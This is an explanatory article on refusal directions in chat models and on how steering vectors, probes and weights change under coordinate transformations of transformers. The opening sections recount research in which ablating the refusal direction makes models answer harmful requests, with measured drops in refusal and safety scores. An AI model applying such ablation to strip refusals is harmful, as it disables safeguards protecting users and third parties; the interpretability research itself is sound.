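# Refusal directions and activation steering under a change of coordinates

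## Activations, coordinates and the refusal direction

A chat model's refusal direction is the direction from its average internal state on harmless requests to its average internal state on harmful ones. Researchers compute it from a few hundred prompts. Adding it to the model's internal state can make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. These are examples of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining the model or changing the prompt.

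Refusal directions and activation steering are topics in mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Results in this field are often lists of numbers. For example, a refusal direction for Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, is a list of 4,096 numbers. These numbers depend on a coordinate system as well as on the model, so many other lists could describe a model with exactly the same behaviour. It is therefore unclear at first sight which claims about refusal directions and steering vectors are about the model itself, and which are only about one way of writing it down.

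### Inside a transformer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in its computation, it holds one vector of d numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Llama-3 8B, d is 4,096. A coordinate is one entry of the vector, such as the 17th.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer builds up its activations by repeated addition. A token's vector starts as an embedding, a list of d numbers that the model stores for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3 8B). Each layer adds to the vector twice. For the token at position i, with activation hᵢ at the start of the layer, the steps are:

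uᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = uᵢ + MLP(uᵢ)

The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Because the components only add, layer 12's contribution is still in the stream, in the same coordinates, at layer 20's input, unless something in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The two equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component and restricts the changes of coordinates that a transformer permits.

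### A vector and the numbers that write it

An activation is an arrow in a space of d dimensions, and its d numbers are the arrow's coordinates in one particular coordinate system. For example, suppose a church stands 3 km east and 4 km north of a harbour. On a map whose grid runs east and north, the walk from the harbour to the church is (3, 4). If we turn the grid so that its first axis points from the harbour to the church, the same walk becomes (5, 0). The walk is still 5 km long, but the second number is no longer the larger one, and only one number now differs from zero.

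The same distinction applies to claims about a language model. "Entry 17 is high on harmful requests" is about one axis of the grid, while "Activations on harmful requests lie further along this arrow" is about a direction. A direction is a vector considered up to positive scaling, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction. It can lie along an axis, but in general it involves every coordinate.

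### Finding a direction and acting on it

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and averages each set. If a is the harmful average and b the harmless one, then

v = a − b

The vector v points along the line between the two averages, and its length is the distance between them. Researchers sort the prompts in different ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction but contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, so a harmful request that the model answered would be grouped with the prompts it did not refuse.

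Steering by addition replaces each activation as follows, with α setting the strength:

h → h + αv

With α = 1, the operation moves an activation by the difference between the two averages. The vector v is a steering vector, meaning a vector that a researcher adds to activations to change what the model does.

Directional ablation removes a component instead. Let r be the vector of length 1 that points the same way as v. Then

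h → h − r(r·h)

The product r·h is a number that measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from h. On the first map, if r points along the walk to the church, it is (0.6, 0.8). If h is (2, 3), then r·h is 3.6 and ablation leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which is at right angles to r. On the turned map, r is (1, 0) and h is (3.6, 0.2), so ablation sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, 0.2). Both calculations describe the same operation. Unlike addition, which shifts every activation by the same amount, ablation removes however much of r each activation contains, so an activation with almost nothing along r hardly changes.

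Ablation is valuable to researchers mainly as a causal measurement. Harmfulness might be detectable in a model's activations even if no later layer uses that information, and Barez and colleagues warn that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. Researchers can test whether later layers use a component by removing it and running the rest of the computation. If refusals disappear and little else changes, the later layers used something that the component carried.

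### The single-direction result

The claim that one direction governs refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. For each model, they computed differences in mean activations between 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They recorded activations at the template tokens between the user's request and the start of the reply, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

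This procedure yields one candidate vector for each such token position in each layer, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues then used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose one vector per model, judging each candidate on how well its removal suppressed refusal, how well its addition induced refusal, and how little it disturbed the model otherwise. They therefore selected the direction partly by its effect on behaviour, though they kept the prompts for the final evaluation separate.

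"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" measured the effect of ablation on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, using two scores. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier model, labels safe. Without intervention, the chat models refused nearly all the requests, and ablation cut refusals sharply. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The scores can differ because a reply can omit every stock phrase and still be harmless. For example, one of the larger models, asked under ablation for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round.

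Adding v had the opposite effect, causing refusals on a set of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions that the models normally answer. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Later measurements found that the strength of this effect varies a good deal between models. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used their own method to choose among the candidate vectors, then added the chosen vector on 512 harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them, while Llama-3.1-70B refused about 70%. The larger model's rate fell to 46% when the direction was chosen using data in which a system prompt made the model refuse everything. In models with weakened refusal training, a larger α did not reliably produce more refusal and sometimes produced less. A claim that a vector "induces refusal" is therefore incomplete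 without the model and the value of α.

Arditi and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to check whether ablation stops refusals by damaging the model in general. Ablation raised the loss of Llama-3 8B Instruct only from 2.348 to 2.362 on a large sample of web text, and from 0.195 to 0.213 on replies that the intact model had written to harmless prompts. Subtracting v suppressed refusal just as well but raised the loss on those replies to 0.441. They suggest that subtraction moves harmless activations, which had little along v to begin with, into a region where the model's activations do not normally lie. The altered model could also repeat a refusal sentence word for word when asked, which counts against the idea that the intervention only blocks certain phrases.

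The refusal direction's effect is better established than its meaning. Arditi and colleagues call their paper an "existence proof" and allow that the direction might represent harm or danger. Their data support this possibility. In four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse, activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, even though base models do not refuse. Chat training seems to have linked an existing representation to refusal. "Refusal direction" is therefore best read as a name for the vector's effect in chat models.

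Work from 2025 and 2026 has qualified the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which every direction can mediate refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), yet steering along any of them changed the model's refusal rate in nearly the same way.

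### An accident of notation?

Suppose someone rewrites a chat model in rotated coordinates. A rotation matrix A takes every activation h to h' = Ah, and matching changes to the weights keep every output the same. But the difference in means, recomputed in the rewritten model, is a new list of 4,096 numbers. The largest entry in the old list may be negligible in the new one. Steering the rewritten model with the old list will push activations in a different direction, with no known connection to refusal. If the choice between such coordinate systems is arbitrary, the list labeled "refusal" starts to look like a product of notation, and the results of the 2024 experiments like facts about the notation rather than the model.

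That inference goes too fast, because it runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Changing a map's grid changes the numbers (3, 4) that describe the walk to the church, but not the walk itself. Similarly, a refusal direction does not depend on coordinates if the same procedure picks out the same arrow when a researcher carries it out in the new coordinates. This can vary between procedures. A difference in means needs only averages and a subtraction, while directional ablation also needs the dot product, which requires a way to measure lengths and angles.

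Only an intervention can show whether a direction affects behaviour, regardless of whether the direction depends on the choice of coordinates. Arditi and colleagues defined all their candidate vectors in the same way, one for each layer and token position, and still had to run the model to find out which worked best. The axis of coordinate 17 depends on the coordinate system by definition, but pushing activations along it might change what the model writes.

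The refusal direction may not be the only direction that controls refusals. If refusals vanish when a researcher removes the component along it, they depended on something in that component, and if they appear when the researcher adds it, the addition was enough to produce them. Neither result rules out other directions, possibly many, that would pass both tests. A change of coordinates doesn't alter the number of such directions, because an invertible matrix maps each one in the old coordinates to exactly one in the new.

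## Which changes of coordinates leave a transformer's behaviour unchanged

Rewriting a chat model in rotated coordinates means changing its weights as well as its activations, because the old weights only work with activations in the old coordinates. Only some changes of coordinates have a matching change to the weights that keeps every output exactly the same. The literature calls these gauge transformations, a term from particle physics that van Nierop (2024) applies to transformers in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. Under van Nierop's definition, the model must give the same next-token probabilities on every possible input, and the rule for changing the weights must not depend on their values, so it can be applied before, during or after training.

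### Correcting the weights

Let A be an invertible d × d matrix, and suppose we want every residual-stream activation h to become h' = Ah. We leave out normalisation at first. Weight matrices then either read from the residual stream, meaning they multiply an activation to produce something else, or write to it, meaning the model adds their output to the stream.

A reading matrix W_in computes W_in h in the original model. In the rewritten model it receives Ah, so its replacement has to undo A:

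W_in' = W_in A⁻¹, which gives W_in' h' = W_in A⁻¹ A h = W_in h

A writing matrix W_out turns some internal vector z into an update W_out z. The update now has to arrive in the new coordinates:

W_out' = A W_out, which gives W_out' z = A(W_out z)

Some components also add a bias, a vector that does not depend on the input. A bias b added to the stream becomes Ab. A bias that a reading component adds to its own result stays the same, because A has already cancelled by then.

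These rules are enough to follow a token through the whole model. Its embedding e becomes Ae, so the stream starts out in the new coordinates. An attention component consists of several heads, and each head multiplies the activation by three reading matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q h, k = W_K h, v = W_V h

By the reading rule, the queries, keys and values are the same numbers as before. The head multiplies token i's query by the key of each earlier token j, turns these products into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values with those weights. The result is therefore also unchanged. Only the last step differs, because the head's output matrix W_O writes to the stream and so now produces A times the old update Δ. The stream then holds Ah + AΔ = A(h + Δ), which is the old sum in the new coordinates.

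The MLP works the same way. When its first matrix reads the activation, A cancels, so the hidden units receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs as in the original model. Its last matrix then writes the result in the new coordinates. This argument applies to every layer. When the matrix that scores the vocabulary reads the final activation, A cancels again, so the logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities) are unchanged.

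On the harbour map, turning the grid changes the walk's coordinates from (3, 4) to (5, 0). Suppose a reading matrix has the single row (1, 2), so it outputs 3 + 8 = 11 on the old grid. The corrected row for the turned grid is (2.2, 0.4), which also outputs 2.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 11. If a component then adds (1, 0) on the old grid, the corrected component adds (0.6, −0.8) on the turned one. The new sum is (5.6, −0.8), which is the old sum (4, 4) in the turned grid's coordinates.

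In an unmodified transformer, the addition also forces every layer to use the same A. If layer 12 used A and layer 13 used a different matrix B, the activation would have to be multiplied by BA⁻¹ between them. The skip connection, which carries the old activation past a component to the point of addition, has no weights that could do this. Van Nierop shows that adding such a matrix to each skip connection lets each layer use its own matrix. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), a method for compressing language models, modifies the skip connections in this way so that different blocks can use different rotations.

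### Why normalisation excludes stretching

So far, any invertible matrix would do. But real transformers normalise an activation before a component reads it, and most of the freedom disappears at this step. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation), which divides an activation by the typical size of its entries:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

The result always has length √d, however long h was. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which we can ignore for now.

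Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that its inverse is its transpose Qᵀ. Since Q keeps lengths the same, the divisor is the same for Qh as for h, and therefore

RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h)

The reading matrix now receives Q times its old input, and W_in Qᵀ corrects for this exactly as before.

Stretching one axis changes the transformer's behaviour. Suppose A doubles the east coordinate of the harbour map. The walks (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5, become (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. RMSNorm divides by these new lengths, so after the reading matrix has undone the stretch, the first activation is 69% of its former size and the second is 59%. To make up for this, the matrix would have to enlarge each activation by a different amount, but its entries are fixed and can't be adjusted for each activation.

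The same reasoning excludes every matrix A that stretches some directions more than others. Suppose some fixed matrix B satisfies RMSNorm(Ah) = B RMSNorm(h) for every nonzero h. RMSNorm's outputs all have the same length, so B must preserve length and is therefore orthogonal. The equation also makes Ah a positive multiple of Bh for every h, so B⁻¹A sends each vector to a multiple of itself. Only multiples of the identity matrix do this to every vector, so A = cQ, where c is a positive number and Q = B is orthogonal.

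Multiplying the embeddings and all the writing matrices and biases by the factor c makes the whole stream c times longer, but the model's behaviour stays the same because each normalisation divides c out again. For the match to be exact, the tiny constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid division by zero must also be multiplied by c². Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, states a broader version in which each layer has its own factor, which again requires adjusting the skip connections. Mazaheri studied a tool that approximates the rest of a network by one matrix per layer, and used this freedom to discard some measurements in advance, because a quantity computed from such a matrix cannot support a claim about the model if it changes when the stream is longer but the model's function is the same.

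### Gains and signed permutations

A normalisation gain γᵢ multiplies coordinate i after the division. The gains form a diagonal matrix D with diagonal entries γ₁ to γ_d, so the full operation is D RMSNorm(h). Llama and Qwen store a separate list of d gains for each normalisation layer.

If the rewritten model is to have the same form, it needs gains of its own, in a diagonal matrix D' that satisfies D'Q = QD. Entry by entry, this means

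γ'ᵢ Qᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼ γⱼ

The new gain γ'ᵢ must equal the old gain γⱼ wherever Qᵢⱼ is not zero. If row i of Q had nonzero entries in columns 3 and 8, for example, γ₃ and γ₈ would have to be equal. So if all the gains are different, each row has only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because the rows of an orthogonal matrix have length 1. Such a Q is a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and can flip the signs of some of them, as when (h₁, h₂, h₃) becomes (−h₃, h₁, h₂). The gains are reordered in the same way, here to (γ₃, γ₁, γ₂), but keep their signs because the minus sign is already in the activation.

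On the harbour map with gains 2 and 1, turning the grid as before would require replacing the gains with the matrix QDQᵀ, whose rows are (1.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 1.64). The normalisation layer stores only two gains, so it cannot represent the off-diagonal entries of −0.48.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves this result for complete models, where two coordinates can mix only if their gains agree in every normalisation layer along the residual stream. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models for such matches. In one normalisation layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates had exactly the same gain, but no two coordinates matched in all 33 of the model's normalisation layers. The other four models also had no two coordinates that matched in every layer. For these five models, the signed permutations are therefore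 the only orthogonal changes of coordinates that leave the gains in place. With d coordinates, there are d! orderings and 2^d choices of sign for each.

The proof covers changes of coordinates that pass through each normalisation in this way. It does not show that any two models with the same function are related by such a change.

### What LayerNorm adds

GPT-2 and BERT, two older models, use LayerNorm instead. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their spread, then applies gains and adds a learned offset to each coordinate. Reordering the entries before subtracting the mean gives the same result as reordering them afterwards, because the mean does not depend on order. This is not true of flipping the sign of a single entry. For example, (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and becomes (−2, −1, 3), so flipping the third entry afterwards gives (−2, −1, −3). Flipping it first gives (1, 2, −6),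 which has mean −1 and becomes (2, 3, −5). Flipping all three entries gives the same result before or after the subtraction, because the mean changes sign too.

Subtracting the mean removes the component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), so a permitted Q must map that vector to a multiple of itself. A signed permutation maps it to a vector of 1s and −1s, which is such a multiple only if all the signs are equal. With its gains stored separately, a LayerNorm model therefore permits any reordering of the coordinates and a sign flip of all of them together, which also flips the offsets. Sweeney points out that software for aligning two models by searching only over reorderings was adequate for LayerNorm but misses the sign changes of individual coordinates that RMSNorm permits.

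### Moving the gains out of the way

The restriction to signed permutations depends on where a model keeps its gains. A reading matrix always follows the gains immediately, and the product of the two is just another matrix:

W_in D RMSNorm(h) = (W_in D) RMSNorm(h)

We can therefore multiply D into W_in and set every gain to 1. This changes neither the function the model computes nor any residual-stream activation. The normalisation then has no gains and commutes with every orthogonal Q, so we can use any rotation or reflection as the change of coordinates.

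In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) used this to make language models smaller. After absorbing the gains, they rewrote the model by the reading and writing rules above, with an orthogonal matrix Q in place of A and Qᵀ in place of A⁻¹. (The paper writes activations as rows, so its Q is the transpose of this one.) They used principal component analysis to choose Q, so that the new axes ran along the directions in which the activations varied most, in descending order. The activations varied very little along the last few axes, so they deleted those coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of test tasks. Phi-2, a much smaller model, kept 90%. The loss came from the deletion, since the rotation alone changes nothing except rounding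 errors.

LayerNorm models need one more step before their residual stream can be rotated, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Let M be the matrix that subtracts the mean, M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the all-ones vector. Ashkboos and colleagues moved this subtraction into the components that write to the stream by multiplying the embeddings and every writing matrix by M. Each update then has mean zero, and so does the sum of the updates, so LayerNorm's own mean subtraction has no effect.

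For example, suppose the embedding is (1, 2, 6) and a component then adds (3, 0, 0). The original model holds (4, 2, 6), and LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4 to get (0, −2, 2). In the converted model, the embedding is (−2, −1, 3) and the update is (2, −1, −1), so their sum is already (0, −2, 2). The gains go into the reading matrices as before, and the offsets go into those matrices' biases, which leaves plain RMSNorm. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this conversion lets a LayerNorm model use arbitrary rotations, which mean subtraction would otherwise prevent because it removes the component along the all-ones direction.

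Unlike absorbing the gains, the conversion changes the residual stream by removing the activations' component along the all-ones vector. The outputs stay the same because LayerNorm was already discarding that component every time the stream was read. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to the activations of a model with LayerNorm therefore doesn't change its output.

Someone who wants to copy coordinate numbers or other per-coordinate data between models in their published format needs the signed permutations, which is the use Sweeney has in mind. A claim about what a model does also has to hold under general rotations, because absorbing the gains and rotating the activations leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream, so general rotations are the relevant test for it. Coordinate systems that give the same outputs can still differ in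 other respects, and trained models tend to have a few coordinates with unusually large values.

### Attention heads and MLP units

The changes of coordinates described so far, such as rotating the residual stream, do not alter the queries, keys and values inside attention heads or the hidden units inside MLPs. These internal spaces also permit their own changes of coordinates, but the rules are different because there is no RMSNorm between the matrices on either side of each space.

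A head's values pass through only a weighted sum. Any invertible matrix N can therefore multiply them, provided that the output matrix undoes it:

v' = Nv and W_O' = W_O N⁻¹

The weighted sum of the vectors Nv is N times the weighted sum of the vectors v, so applying N⁻¹ recovers the original sum. Stretching is allowed here, unlike in the residual stream. The angle between two value vectors is therefore not a property of the model's function, because a different choice of N could change it to almost any other angle.

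Queries and keys affect the output only through their products. If M is now any invertible matrix acting on the queries, the keys can compensate:

q' = Mq and k' = (M⁻¹)ᵀk, which gives q'·k' = qᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀk = q·k

Van Nierop derives both freedoms, with a separate pair of matrices for every head in every layer. The derivation leaves out rotary position encoding, which Llama and Qwen models use to represent word order. This encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. M must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after these rotations. Because the pairs rotate at different speeds, M can only rotate and rescale each pair. The encoding does not affect the values, so they keep their full freedom.

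Van Nierop also counts how many numbers in a model's weights are redundant because of these symmetries. A model with L layers, H heads per layer and a head width of m has 2LHm² redundant numbers inside its heads. A residual stream of width d adds another (d − 1)(d − 2)/2, the number of independent rotations that leave the all-ones vector fixed. For GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, a head width of 64 and a residual stream width of 768, the total is 1,179,648 + 293,761 = 1,473,409, or about 1.3% of its parameters.

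The count for the residual stream assumes plain normalisation. If GPT-2 keeps its normalisation gains fixed, no continuous rotation leaves its behaviour unchanged, and the second term drops to zero. Van Nierop's figure of 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA is too high because about 84 million of it comes from coordinate changes for queries and keys, most of which rotary encoding rules out.

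Van Nierop regards the redundant numbers as wasted calculation, because changing them during training doesn't affect the model's error. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, instead use similar symmetries in a training method that takes each step in a rotated coordinate system. They report that it was 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficient as the standard optimiser AdamW, and hypothesise that the gain comes from exploiting the rotational symmetries of the residual stream and of queries and keys.

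An MLP's hidden units allow much less freedom in the choice of coordinates, because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two hidden units receive (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No change to the next matrix can correct this for all inputs. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) explain the general reason in *Contravariance Theory*. ReLU has a kink at zero, which shows up in the activations of later layers that use the unit. A linear map cannot move the kink to a different axis without leaving a visible difference.

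Reordering the units never changes the model's behaviour, as long as the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the last follow the same order. Flipping a unit's sign usually does, because ReLU maps 1 to 1 but −1 to 0, and GELU and SiLU are also asymmetric. Rescaling a unit by a positive number works for ReLU, since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), but not in general for GELU or SiLU.

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use gated MLPs, which have more freedom. A gated MLP computes two numbers for each hidden unit and multiplies them:

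output = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the normalised activation, σ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The W_up branch is linear, so we can multiply a unit's row in W_up by any nonzero number, such as −3, and divide its column in W_down by the same number without changing the output. Both the sign and the size of a gated unit's activation are therefore conventions. The gate branch contains σ, so its units can only be reordered, and the two branches must use the same order. Sweeney derives these rules and notes that these changes can be combined freely with changes of coordinates in the residual stream, because the two act on different sides of each matrix.

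### A numerical check

In exact arithmetic, a permitted change leaves the logits unchanged. On a computer, adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so small differences are normal. Sweeney applied random permitted changes to seven models and recorded the largest difference in any output score, using five short prompts for the language models and five random images for ViT-B/16, an image classifier.

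Five of the models permit signed permutations: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B-chat, TinyLlama-1.1B and T5-small. The other two, BERT-base and ViT-B/16, use LayerNorm, and Sweeney tested them only with reorderings. The largest difference across the seven models was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, for Llama-2-7B-chat.

Sweeney also made two changes that should fail. The first flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which was not among the seven and whose LayerNorm does not permit such flips. The logits changed by as much as 105.8. The second used a permitted change on TinyLlama but broke one of the writing rules. TinyLlama normally has no biases, so Sweeney added some to the components that write to the stream in the first layer and left them in the old coordinates, which produced a difference of 10.1. The two errors are roughly 800,000 and 80,000 times as large as the worst permitted case, so the test would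 have exposed a mistake in the rules even with so few prompts. The derivation already covers all inputs, and the measurements add evidence that it matches the models people actually run. They cover only reorderings and sign flips, not general rotations.

The table lists the permitted changes for each space. Every residual-stream row also allows scaling the whole stream by one positive factor, which would preserve ratios of lengths but not the lengths themselves.

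| Space | Permitted changes | What they preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains absorbed, or LayerNorm converted to it | Any rotation or reflection | Lengths, angles and dot products |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with separate gains that differ between coordinates | Reordering, and sign flips of individual coordinates | All of the above, and the set of axes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with separate gains that differ between coordinates | Reordering, and one sign flip of all coordinates together | All of the above, and whether two entries have the same sign |
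| Queries and keys in one head | Any invertible matrix on the queries, with its inverse transpose on the keys; with rotary encoding, only rotation and rescaling within each pair | The product of each query with each key |
| Values in one head | Any invertible matrix | Weighted sums, but not lengths or angles |
| Hidden units of a plain MLP | Reordering; with ReLU, also positive rescaling | The axis of each unit and the sign of its activation |
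| Hidden units of a gated MLP | Reordering, and any nonzero rescaling of the linear branch | The axis of each unit and the value of its gate |

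## What a change of basis does to a steering vector, a probe and a list of coordinates

Researchers usually save steering vectors in files separate from the model's weights. They do the same with linear probes, which score activations for a property such as harmfulness. Rewriting the model in new coordinates converts the weights but not these files, so anyone who wants to use them with the rewritten model has to convert them too.

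### The conversion rules

Suppose every activation h becomes h' = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so it changes in the same way as they do. If v leads from h to h + v in the old coordinates, then in the new ones it has to lead from Ah to A(h + v), and the difference is

v' = Av

A linear probe contains a read-out vector w, and its score for an activation is the product w·h. For the score to stay the same, w has to undo A:

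w' = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, which gives w'·h' = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

This is the same rule as for matrices that read activations, applied to a matrix with a single row. The matrix that scores the vocabulary has one such row for each token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to show that any invertible change of the final activations leaves the next-token predictions unchanged if this matrix is transformed to match. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) gives the same pair of rules for scores that measure how strongly a concept is present.

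For example, let the activation be h = (2, 1), the steering vector v = (1, 0) and the probe w = (3, 1), so that the probe's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If A doubles the first coordinate, then h' = (4, 1), v' = (2, 0) and w' = (1.5, 1), and the score is still 1.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 7. If we had also doubled the first entry of w, the score would have been 6 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 25.

The two rules agree when A is a rotation or reflection Q, because then (Q⁻¹)ᵀ = Q. This makes the difference easy to overlook in the residual stream, where normalisation excludes uneven stretching. Sweeney works with signed permutations, so a single rule covers both steering vectors and probe directions. But even in the residual stream, multiplying the whole stream by a factor c multiplies the steering vector v by c and divides the probe direction w by c. Among the values inside an attention head, where any invertible matrix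 is allowed, the two can point in quite different directions after the change of basis.

Some analyses also shift every activation by a fixed vector t, for instance to centre the activations on zero. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) includes this case. The shift has no effect on v, because v is the difference between two points and both move by t. It would change the probe's score, so a probe with bias b needs the new bias b' = b − w'·t to compensate.

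### Steering with a probe

Researchers often train a probe and then steer with its read-out vector w, replacing h with h + αw. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a "basic type mismatch" in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. The same recipe can produce different interventions on models with the same behaviour, because the result depends on the coordinates. With the numbers above and α = 1, adding w turns (2, 1) into (5, 2), which scores 17. In the stretched coordinates, the recipe adds (1.5, 1) to (4, 1) and gets (5.5, 2), which scores 10.25.

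Yao and colleagues prove that the only recipe for turning w into a steering vector that works for every invertible A is the one that always returns the zero vector. In two dimensions, for example, w = (1, 0) reads the first coordinate. It stays the same under any invertible change that keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with a mixture of the two, so the recipe must return the same numbers before and after each of these changes. But a steering vector must also follow the rule v' = Av, and every nonzero vector changes under at least one of them. An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, provides a way to convert w into a nonzero steering vector, but this works only for changes that preserve the inner product.

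Park and colleagues propose a different way to steer with a probe, for the last activation before the model scores the vocabulary. They average the tokens' read-out vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token, add αw to this average, and then find the activation that would produce the new average. A change of coordinates transforms the average by the same rule as w, so adding them gives the same result in any coordinates. They prove that, where a best solution exists, their method reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change in the output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original ones.

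They illustrate the difference with Gemma-3-4B, which had to continue a sentence about what it costs US taxpayers "to build and". The probe was for third-person verb forms. As they increased the strength of ordinary addition, a good deal of probability went to the unrelated word "to" before reaching the third-person forms. Their own method moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

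Even a vector of the right kind can work for reading a concept but not for steering toward it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that align well with examples of a concept, yet adding them reliably suppresses the concept. A change of coordinates can neither cause nor fix this mismatch, because the mismatch depends on how the rest of the model processes the activation.

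### Steering by addition has the same effect

Suppose a researcher adds αv to the residual stream at layer 12. In the rewritten model, the researcher adds αv' instead:

h' + αv' = Ah + αAv = A(h + αv)

The result is the steered activation of the original model, written in the new coordinates. The corrected weights act on it as they do on any other activation, so the two models give the same logits with the same strength α. The logits also match when vectors are added at several layers or tokens, because each addition preserves the relation between the two models.

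*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives this proof for an activation that passes through one weight matrix and a nonlinear function, where A can be any invertible matrix. In a complete transformer, A must be one of the permitted changes.

The rotation by 45 degrees has the rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Applied to the example, it gives

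h' = (0.71, 2.12), v' = (0.71, 0.71), w' = (1.41, 2.83)

In the old coordinates, steering with strength 2 moves h from (2, 1) to (4, 1) and raises the score from 7 to 13. In the new coordinates, it moves h' from (0.71, 2.12) to (2.12, 3.54). The score is still 0.71 × 1.41 + 2.12 × 2.83 = 7 before steering and 2.12 × 1.41 + 3.54 × 2.83 = 13 afterwards (calculated with unrounded numbers). The steering vector now changes both coordinates equally instead of only the first, but its effect on the score is the same.

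If the researcher forgets to convert v and adds 2 × (1, 0) to h', the result is (2.71, 2.12) and the score rises only to 9.83.

### A recomputed difference in means needs no conversion

A researcher who has lost the old file, or never had one, can run the harmful and harmless prompts through the rewritten model and subtract the averages again. Each recorded activation is now A times what it was. So is each average, because multiplying by A and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then multiplying. If the old averages were a and b, the new difference is

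Aa − Ab = A(a − b) = Av

This equals the converted steering vector, even though the researcher never used A and does not need to know that anyone rewrote the model. The equality is exact for any set of prompts, even a small or badly chosen one, as long as both models receive the same prompts.

A procedure is equivariant if its result changes in step with the coordinates and so still describes the same object. A score is invariant because its value stays the same. For any claim about a model's representations, Yao and colleagues require the procedure that produces the object to be equivariant and the statement about the object to be invariant. The claim "Adding twice the difference in means raises this probe's score by 6" meets both requirements, provided that the probe is also converted to the new coordinates.

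An extra step can easily break this equivariance. Suppose a researcher computes a difference in means and then simplifies it by setting every entry except the largest to zero. On the harbour map, the walk (3, 4) would become (0, 4), which leads due north. On the turned map, the same walk is (5, 0), so it would stay unchanged and still lead to the church. Setting entries to zero is therefore not equivariant even under rotations, although the subtraction is equivariant under every invertible A.

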